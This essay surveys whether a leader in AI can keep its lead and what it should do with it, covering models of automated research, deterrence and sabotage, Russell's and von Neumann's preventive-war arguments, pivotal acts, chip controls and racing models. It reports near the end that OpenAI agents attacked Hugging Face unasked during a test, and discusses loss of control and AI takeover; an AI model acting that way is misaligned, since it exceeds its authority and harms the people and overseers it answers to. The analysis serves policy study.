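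The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and it could be too high or too low. An engineer may write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. To improve the estimate, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Knowing only how much of a company's code or research AI handles isn't enough to tell how much AI speeds up the research.

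Bottlenecks could also weaken the feedback. AI may be able to do most of a research project but lack the judgement to choose which project is worth doing. Laboratories may run short of good data or computers for experiments. A shortage of computers would slow everyone, but it would slow a follower more if the leader had more computers.

A leader can benefit from its own AI even without self-sustaining acceleration. If each point on Epoch AI's index adds 9% to research productivity, the 8-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models would roughly double productivity, since $1.09^8 \approx 2.0$. At 15% a point, productivity would triple. But a follower that can buy access to the leader's best model gets much of the same help, so the leader gains most from models it keeps to itself.

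Feedback also increases the advantage from a lead of a given length. RAND cites an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that fully automated AI research would speed up software progress three to six times. Software efficiency would then double every one or two months instead of every six. If efficiency doubles every $d$ months, a lead of $L$ months is an advantage of $2^{L/d}$ times, so a six-month lead is a factor of 2 when the doubling time is six months, 8 when it is two months, and 64 when it is one.

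*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research group Forethought, simulates such a period, with a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought expects a significant extra acceleration just as AI overtakes the best people in broad areas of science and engineering, but warns that guesswork strongly affects the results. If the acceleration runs into a limit, the follower reaches the same limit six months later, so a leader ahead by a factor of 64 would have only those months to use that lead.

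### Whether months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated research could compress decades of progress into a very short time, so even a lead of months could have great military value. In a passage that *Against racing to AGI* quotes, he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

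Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that advocates of racing seem to imagine a particular level of AI that gives its owner power over everyone with anything weaker. Progress may be more continuous. A country with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival one step behind could still have weapons, defences and planning good enough that attacking it would do the leader more harm than good.

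This reply works only if a lead of a few months amounts to a level or two. If automated research took the leader from level 15 to level 30 in six months, a rival six months behind would still be at level 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a gap this large could be decisive. They doubt that leads will get so large, partly because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than advancing the frontier. But they allow that better algorithms might escape this limit, with each new model finding more efficient ways to train the next.

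Even a large lead in AI would not win a war unless the leader could turn it into a military advantage. Citing work by Jeffrey Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced slowly, so AI may not be able to speed up weapons production soon. If building the weapons took two years, a rival six months behind in AI would have its own designs long before the leader had finished production. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore more plausible for weapons a leader could use almost at once, such as cyberattacks, than for drones or missiles.

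A very fast takeoff also makes it harder for anyone to stay in charge. The leader would hand more and more of its research to systems it had little time to test. If it lost control of them, its lead over other countries would no longer matter, because no person or government would hold the advantage.

### Lasting economic dominance

A leader might also become dominant over many years by getting richer. RAND's model has a leading and a following bloc, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. It is easiest to follow in the equation for the gap in quality, $x$:

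$$\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta z.$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is how fast the gap in quality is growing, and $\phi$ is a temporary head start. The gap in use is $z$, and $\beta$ is how much a bloc improves its AI by using it. If $\lambda_x$ is negative, imitation closes the quality gap. If it is positive, being ahead makes the leader pull further ahead, as in an intelligence explosion.

The leader can pull away even if $\lambda_x$ is negative, because wide use of AI produces data that improve it, and better AI leads to wider use. If $\rho$ is the strength of the effect of quality on use, and $\lambda_z$ is the rate at which the gap in use would otherwise close, the lead grows when $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$, provided there is enough hardware. In one of RAND's illustrations, $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9 and both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2, so $\beta\rho$ is 0.81, $\lambda_x\lambda_z$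 is 0.04, and the lead grows. In another, where progress stalls, $\beta\rho$ is 0.005 and $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and drew most of the other values at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start. The leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 38.8% of runs with a three-month head start and slow-moving investment, and in 62.0% of runs with a 24-month head start and fast-moving investment. To get that far ahead, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after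 20 years.

In this model, the strength of the feedback matters more than the length of the head start. Strong feedback can turn a three-month lead into lasting dominance, while even a two-year lead can disappear without it.

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges RAND chose and are not forecasts. RAND drew $\lambda_x$ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight had a self-reinforcing lead in technology by assumption. These runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have had such a lead. RAND set the upper end by assuming that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. A follower that automated its own research six months later or stole the leader's model would not fit these assumptions.

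Only 82 of the hundredfold gaps arose without a self-reinforcing lead in technology, nearly all of them through spending on hardware. Learning from use alone produced just two, because wider use soon runs into a shortage of chips and data centres. The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, and it leaves out alliances and any loss of control over AI. The model also measures income, not military power, as RAND's companion article notes.

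Economic dominance would come much more slowly than the military advantage Aschenbrenner has in mind. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one, though some runs took only three years. The follower would have time to respond, and RAND tested whether it could prevent such a gap by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and other hardware. When the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, even the strongest restrictions prevented the gap in only 11.5% of the runs with an intelligence explosion, compared with 92.8% of those without one. Acting earlier raised the 11.5% to about 25%. A follower that fears an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to act before it is sure one is happening.

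### Nuclear deterrence and sabotage

To dominate a nuclear-armed follower, the leader would need to prevent retaliation, either by finding and destroying nearly all of the follower's missiles and submarines or by stopping its government from ordering a launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might eventually help with both, by locating hidden submarines and by attacking command systems very quickly. The leader would have to be confident that the attack would work the first time, even though it could not have tested it against the follower's weapons.

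If the follower merely suspects that the leader will soon be able to disarm it, it may put its nuclear forces on higher alert or attack while it still can. A growing lead could therefore put the leader in more danger before it became useful.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that rivals would step in before a leader got that far. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* describes how this would work: a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would secretly sabotage the project, openly launch cyberattacks on it or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that such attacks, or the threat of them, would cost a state much less than other ways of protecting its survival, such as investing massively in its own race, and would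 be less likely to fail. If every major power understood this, none would try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect to lose the project. If they are right, a would-be leader would have to stay ahead while others were trying to stop it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the threat of sabotage seriously but doubt that it would deter a leader for long. A strike on a data centre destroys computers, but researchers elsewhere would go on improving algorithms and chip designs. With those improvements, a project could eventually do the same work without a large data centre that anyone could target. Sabotage might therefore only delay a leader. The threat also works only if both sides believe in it, and a government that doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous or decisive may not expect anyone to attack over it.

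Secrecy makes this worse. The leader Kokotajlo describes gets ahead by hiding its work, but a rival that can't see the work may assume the worst. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet there. It might believe this because the opponent has started to hide its projects. A leader could reassure its rivals by letting them inspect its work, but it would risk giving away the innovations that kept it ahead.

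Good defences create a similar problem. A government-backed project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses in its software, and it could watch its staff and buildings closely. Few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in recent wars between countries with strong cyber forces. If rivals could no longer sabotage the leader by stealth, their only remaining option would be missile strikes, and using them against a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

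## The case that the leader should restrain its rivals

A follower might attack a leader to stop it from pulling away. A leader might equally act first, to stop the follower from catching up. The argument that it should do so has four premises:

1. The technology could cause a catastrophe in careless or hostile hands.
2. Other parties will soon have it.
3. Only the leader can stop them, and only for a short time.
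4. Stopping them would do less harm than letting them go on.

If all four premises are true, the leader should act while it still can. People often leave the last one unstated, though much of the disagreement is about it.

The argument's best-known defenders emphasise different parts of it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell stressed that the American monopoly on atomic bombs would be brief. The mathematician John von Neumann stressed the conflict with the Soviet Union, which he thought was inevitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks carelessness alone could cause a catastrophe, so a leader would have to stop even well-meaning rivals. The engineer Eric Drexler agreed that the first holder of a powerful technology would briefly have overwhelming strength, but argued against using it for conquest.

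### Russell's ultimatum

In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) proposed an international authority that would control all uranium, take over every existing bomb and bomb factory, and have enough troops to guard them. He expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. He also proposed, as a less desirable option, that the United States use its "temporary superiority" to insist that every other country disarm unless it joined a close military alliance with the United States and shared its military secrets. If this took one or two wars, he thought they would be brief and end in American victory.

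By October 1945 Russell had worked out the ultimatum in more detail. In an article quoted in the philosopher David Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he imagined a confederation that the Soviet Union would be free to join. If it still refused after time to think, he argued, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) lists Russell's conditions for such a war. Peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the confederation had to be democratic and able to win without exhausting itself, and its purpose had to be to create a system that made future wars less likely. The need to win without exhaustion set a time limit, because the Soviet Union would eventually have enough bombs to make such a victory impossible.

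Russell was bleak about what would happen after that. According to the New Zealand news agency N.Z.P.A., he told an Amsterdam audience in October 1947 that in a war between two nuclear powers, Soviet troops would occupy western continental Europe and American troops would occupy Britain. Each side would then bomb the territory the other held. That December he proposed telling the Soviet Union to join the alliance or face war, and said he was inclined to think it would give in.

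Scholars disagree about whether this was a call for preventive war. Perkins distinguishes three positions: wanting war whatever the Soviets did, threatening war in the belief that they would yield, and threatening war in the belief that they would not. He finds that until 1947 Russell publicly supported a threat he expected to work. Russell became less confident in 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and as the Soviets continued to refuse the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. That May he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

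In November Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before the Soviets had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He clearly preferred an early war to the other two. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered this as a call for a nuclear strike, but his account omitted the condition about continued aggression. Perkins adds that Russell was answering a question about Britain's chances of surviving another war, and that he actually recommended strengthening Western defences.

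Blitz doesn't think a conditional threat counts as advocating preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession. Another scholar, Douglas Lackey, thinks the condition made almost no difference, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist. The distinction between threatening war and advocating it matters for judging Russell's intentions, but less for judging the risk, since the threat might have failed. Russell said in 1959 that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

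We can write the comparison he was making as an inequality. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival gives in to a threat, and suppose that refusal means an early war with cost $E$. Let $q$ be the chance that waiting leads to a later war, with cost $C$. The threat does less expected harm than waiting if

$$(1-p)E < qC.$$

If there is only a 20% chance that the rival gives in, and a later war would be ten times as bad as an early one, threatening does less expected harm than not threatening as long as the chance of a later war is above 8%. That threshold rises to 40% if the later war would be only twice as bad. Russell's case therefore depended heavily on an early war being short and one-sided, and Perkins accepts Lackey's point that Russell was wrong about how winnable it was. Russell may also have been inconsistent about this. N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing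 Atomic War* reports him as saying, in the same December address, that a world war in which even one side had the bomb would probably end all life.

The American diplomat George Kennan warned that open threats can make it impossible for a government very concerned about its prestige to yield, even when yielding would be sensible. Blitz finds no sign that Russell ever addressed this risk. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed starting one without the Soviet Union and letting it join later. Blitz thinks this would only have postponed the problem, since in the twentieth century states accepted new international bodies only after major wars.

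### Von Neumann's preventive war

Von Neumann seems to have offered the Soviet Union no way to avoid an attack. According to his obituary in *Life*, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), he urged the United States after the Second World War to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. Like Russell, he wanted a world government. He thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, but that no world government was possible while Soviet communism dominated half the world.

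Blair quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" This is the usual evidence for his view, but it is reported speech, and Blair doesn't say who heard it.

The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the year before, so by then an attack could only have prevented it from building a large stock. Time's *Background For War* sets out the argument for striking then. The Soviets might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. The United States could keep making more bombs than the Soviets, but this would not protect it, because 500 would be as decisive as 50,000. A leader can therefore keep its numerical lead and still lose its chance to restrain a rival. As Time recognised, the argument also assumed that a first strike could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic capabilities.

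### Drexler's leading force

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) discusses assemblers, hypothetical tiny machines that could make a vast range of things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected their first holder, which he called the leading force, to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He thought it would probably use that advantage to make sure no opponent caught up. His advice was more cautious than this prediction.

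He rejected a worldwide ban because he could see no natural place to draw the line. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, just as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings benefits people want. Inspectors would also have to find machines too small to see and software that someone could keep anywhere. He thought nuclear weapons were easier to control because they need rare isotopes and fairly large plants.

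If inspection couldn't work, imposing a ban by force would mean conquering and occupying countries with nuclear weapons. The conqueror would then have to watch the whole world indefinitely and refrain from developing the technology itself. Drexler did not trust any power to do this. He expected someone to eventually develop the weapons in secret, after the ban had stopped open work on defences.

He wrote that a balance of power would be unstable, because with self-copying weapons or advanced AI even a one-day lag could be fatal. He therefore advised the democracies to keep a large enough lead to proceed carefully, and to use the time to build *active shields*, automated defences that respond only to attacks. One example was a space-based system that would fire at any massed launch of missiles, whichever side launched them. He said the democracies should invite the Soviet Union to take part,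 avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, and let other countries inspect the shields.

Drexler's shield may be closer to Russell's ultimatum in practice than it sounds. A shield that stopped every attack would leave rivals unable to use force, and Drexler compares it to a police force facing only what attackers can gather in secret. Russell's plan, as Perkins describes it, would also have let the Soviet Union govern itself but left it unable to make war. A government that saw the shield as a plan to disarm it might attack before the shield was ready. Drexler recognised a similar danger in a secret, all-out programme, and wanted openness partly for that reason.

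### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky calls the step a leader would have to take a *pivotal act*, a single action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a careful developer can't make the world safe just by refusing to build a dangerous system. He suggests that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and any of them might do it by accident. His usual example of a pivotal act is using AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He doesn't advocate this particular act, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

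The leader would have to trust such a powerful AI with an enormous task in the outside world, and the AI would have to get it right the first time. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to do the job, and that nobody knows how to make a strong one safe. In 2023 he called instead for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which would bind the leader too, with air strikes if necessary on data centres that broke it.

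Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning such an act does harm. A company that means to shut down every other AI project by hacking, sabotage or threats has to hire people who accept hostility towards the rest of the world. Other laboratories will distrust it and be less willing to work with it on safety. They will also have a reason to race, because they will expect whoever finishes first to shut them down. These effects begin once others suspect the plan, even if the company never gets ahead. Critch also disputed that the leader would have to act alone. It could show governments how dangerous the technology was, and they could restrict it by law.

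Defenders of pivotal acts reply that governments may not respond even to a clear demonstration. Millions of people died of COVID-19, and governments still haven't agreed on a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. If no agreement is possible, the leader gives up little by making one less likely. This reply is weaker against the worry about racing. Rivals who expect to be shut down may speed up or hide their work, which gives the leader less time to act and makes it harder to find everyone it has to stop.

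### From chip controls to force

Most current proposals for restraining rivals in AI start by restricting inputs, such as chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aims were to limit China's development of advanced weapons and its use of the technology for repression. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had gone further. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A policy could limit China's weapons or preserve the US lead without doing both. For example, it might leave China with too few chips to train the best AI models but enough for its weapons.

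Dario Amodei has defended the controls mainly as a way to stay ahead. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he writes that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Aschenbrenner also praises the controls in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, but doesn't think they are enough. He estimated in 2024 that Chinese chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, a price he thought China could afford. He was more worried that China would steal American algorithms or finished models, and wanted laboratories to improve their security urgently.

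Measures against distillation limit what rivals can learn from a model's answers. Developers forbid customers to train competing models on those answers, close accounts they suspect of doing so, and hide parts of a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. When Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership in 2025, it said it wanted to prevent distillation and to keep its models from serving hostile militaries and intelligence agencies. Rivals can still develop the same abilities themselves, but it may take them longer.

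Some defenders of a lead want to offer rivals something in return for restraint. Under Amodei's "entente strategy", which Mateusz discusses, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage and then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. In return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, China would get a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology and ultimately relied on American military power.

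Aschenbrenner doubts that evenly matched rivals could make such a deal, because either side could gain a decisive lead by cheating. But once one side has clearly won, he thinks it could destroy its rival's nuclear deterrent, and the rival would then have little reason to trust a promise to leave it alone. He recognises that the rival might prefer to sabotage the leader before an offer came. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, because the rival could still retaliate if the leader broke its promise, but the leader would probably have to concede more.

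Ordered from denial of inputs to force, the measures are:

| Measure | What the leader does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Denying inputs | Withholds chips, equipment or raw materials | Control of a scarce supply |
| Denying knowledge | Protects its models and blocks distillation | Security good enough to stop spies and copying |
| Agreement backed by enforcement | Offers benefits, inspects and punishes cheating | A way to detect cheating, and promises the rival can believe |
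| Sabotage | Damages the rival's projects in secret | Access to them, and a way to avoid retaliation |
| Threat of war | Demands that the rival stop or disarm | Enough strength to make the threat believable |
| Attack | Destroys the rival's programme | Enough superiority to survive or prevent retaliation |

A leader can't assume it can stop at the level it chooses. A rival that loses access to chips may respond with theft or sabotage. Mateusz points out that a country that thinks it will probably win a race may still be tempted to attack, because attacking could remove its remaining chance of losing. He complains that most people who want the United States to race don't explain what it should do with an advantage.

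### When rivals are close

If several parties tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, the leader will most urgently want to restrain its rivals when it is least able to. A leader that is three months ahead has three months to stop everyone else, and planning an attack or negotiating an agreement may take longer than that. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while two years might be enough to stabilize the situation.

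The number of rivals also matters. If the leader has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all five in Yudkowsky's example is only about 59%, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, stopping four would not be enough. Russell's plan was simpler, because he was mainly concerned with one rival and expected the American monopoly to last a few years.

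A leader ten years ahead could restrain its rivals much more easily, but it would have less reason to hurry. It could spend several years negotiating or building defences before considering force. The argument is therefore most persuasive when rivals could catch up soon but the leader is still far enough ahead to stop them all. With some technologies, no leader may ever be in that position.

A leader can restrain rivals by denying them inputs, even when they have the same ideas. Russell wanted an international authority to control uranium, and advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Today's most capable models need huge data centres, which are much easier to find than the intangible software that Drexler thought would make AI hard to police. But Yudkowsky expects smaller and smaller projects to become able to build dangerous AI. If he is right, the controls would have to apply to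 smaller and smaller quantities of chips, until the leader was trying to police ordinary computers.

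## The case that the leader should slow down or share

A leader has alternatives to using its lead against its rivals. It can take longer over safety than a company or country in a close race could risk. It can also offer to give up part of its advantage in return for common rules that will still hold once the advantage has gone. Both options disappear when rivals catch up, so people who favour them share Russell's urgency but draw a different conclusion from it.

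### Bohr and Stimson on the atomic bomb

The physicist Niels Bohr, who had joined the Allied bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark, made this argument a year before the first test. In a July 1944 memorandum, he told President Franklin Roosevelt that the bomb would endanger everyone long after any advantage from it had gone. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the project early and begin discussing how to control the bomb. An approach made before the bomb existed might build trust, but one made afterwards could look like a threat. In September, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected the idea and agreed to keep the project secret and make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

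Bohr later argued for openness in general. In a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, he proposed that countries give one another free access to information, including about their weapons. He thought no agreement on atomic energy could work if each side had to guess what the other was building.

On 11 September 1945, a month after the bombing of Nagasaki, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson recommended in a memorandum to President Harry Truman that the United States approach the Soviet Union directly, after talking to the British. The United States would offer to stop improving and making atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also lock away its existing bombs if all three countries agreed never to use one without the others' consent. They could also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy.

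The month before Russell published his ultimatum, Stimson guessed that the Soviet Union would learn to make the bomb in 4 to 20 years. He thought the exact number mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners by then. He expected that if the Americans negotiated while showing off their new weapon, the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder to build their own. His reasoning was partly personal: "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He had earlier considered demanding political reform in the Soviet Union as a condition of sharing, but came to believe this would cause resentment and make agreement less likely.

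Truman's cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September and split over it. The navy secretary, James Forrestal, firmly opposed it. The United States never made the offer Stimson had proposed. It later put forward the Baruch Plan at the United Nations, but the plan failed.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, at the early end of Stimson's range, so he was right that the monopoly would be short. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted a halt. Stimson also said little about how the three countries would check on one another. A Soviet programme was already under way, and Stalin could have agreed to stop it and then continued in secret.

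### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models how much safety a leader can choose and still win when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

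Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the hostility between teams. If $e$ is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and if $e$ is 0, it doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the second team can win only by choosing a level below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The second team therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

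$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

When the teams are bitter enemies ($e = 1$), the leader's safety level can be only as high as its lead. A lead of 0.2 therefore allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If $e$ is 0.5, the same lead allows a level of 0.4, because the second team would rather lose to a fairly careful leader than win recklessly. If $e$ is 0.2 or below, the same lead allows the leader to be completely safe. A leader can therefore be safer if it gets further ahead or makes defeat less painful for its rivals, for example by promising them a share of the benefits.

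The number of teams and what they know also affect the risk. The table gives the winner's safety level in each case, capped at 1, where $n$ is the number of teams. The percentages are for an example with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | $\mu/(ne)$ | 0% | 60% |
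| Only its own | $c/(1+(n-1)e)$ | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | $\Delta/e$ | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous partly because the top two are likely to be closer together. In the example, the average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Knowledge of capabilities is also dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains less from the same cut. But when hostility is mild and the teams have similar capabilities, the race can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

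This seems to count against Bohr, who thought openness would make everyone safer. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information about a rival only to adjust their own risks. Bohr wanted openness so that countries could make an agreement and check whether others kept it. Developers could act on both views by letting outsiders check their precautions without revealing how capable their unreleased systems are.

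### When both sides would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Unlike the earlier model, the preprint lets a disaster be far worse than defeat. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Both countries suffer the harm from losing control, $C$, which is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so $C = 2$ means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

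If its rival is pausing, a country prefers to pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{1-s}{\sigma}\right)\right)q - 1.$$

Here $q$ is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, $s$ is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. $W$ is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well. With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a case Roussel and colleagues plot, the right-hand side is about $5.2q - 1$. If the rival is racing, pausing is riskier and the condition becomes roughly $C \ge 19.7q - 1$.

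| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either country, when they are level | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any $C$ | $C$ above 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | $C$ above 3.6 | $C$ above 16.4 |

When the two are level and $C$ is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other.

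Trust matters less when there is a clear leader. Once $C$ passes 1.4, the leader pauses on its own, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. But the laggard keeps racing until $C$ reaches 3.6, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". A larger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Reducing the winner's advantage, $W$, makes both more willing. If $W$ falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold drops from 3.6 to 2.2.

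The model favors the leader by assuming that, if both countries pause, the leader keeps the same chance of winning later. A real leader would worry that the laggard might use the pause to copy its work. The model also assumes that the race happens only once, between two players who each know how far ahead or behind they are.

Governments act on what they believe $C$ to be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that these beliefs are shifting towards a moratorium. They cite surveys of the public and of researchers, the international declaration on AI risks made at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety tests. But the model depends on the view of whoever is in power, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

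### Racing on its own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing is extremely dangerous if the assumptions held by its supporters are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. The paper doesn't try to estimate how much harm losing control would do.

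Rivals that understand what is at stake may attack the leader's project, as Hendrycks and his co-authors also argue. The leader could avoid this only in three cases. Its rivals might not understand the technology, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The leader might hide the project, but that would be hard because the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, which the leader might lose.

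The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only very fast improvement would give a decisive advantage, and that such speed would also make the AI harder to control. Even if the leader's government kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as much power over their own citizens as over foreigners, so a country that raced to protect its democracy might lose it.

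Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody race and would race only if it expected others to. If so, inspectors could solve much of the problem, and a superintelligence project should be easier to distinguish from ordinary AI than many weapons programmes are from civilian industry. This last claim is less secure. Drexler thought there was no natural place to draw such a line in AI, and today's developers use the same chips and often the same models for research and for ordinary customers.

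A supporter of racing could accept all these dangers and still argue that a hostile country winning would be worse. That argument depends on whether the rival is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and recommends that the United States work on safety both alone and with others to avoid provoking China. Katzke and Futerman also point out that a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

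### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, merging the two best teams removes the leader's closest rival and lets the merged team be more cautious.

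The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, but the company decides for itself whether another project is close enough to AGI and shares its values. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as currently winning the AI race. OpenAI has responded to Anthropic's recent proposals by asking for common rules, and has kept competing.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not make one of its own models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The version that took effect in February 2026 made a pause depend on Anthropic having a significant lead. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace for everyone.

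The old promise could have required Anthropic to stop while a reckless rival overtook it. The new one avoids this, but it makes the company's caution depend on how well its competitors are doing as well as on how dangerous its own models are. Anthropic could pause over a model one year and not pause over an equally dangerous one the next, only because another company had caught up.

### Pacing the frontier

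In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though no one had asked them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

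Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought they were an excellent source of evidence, and that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
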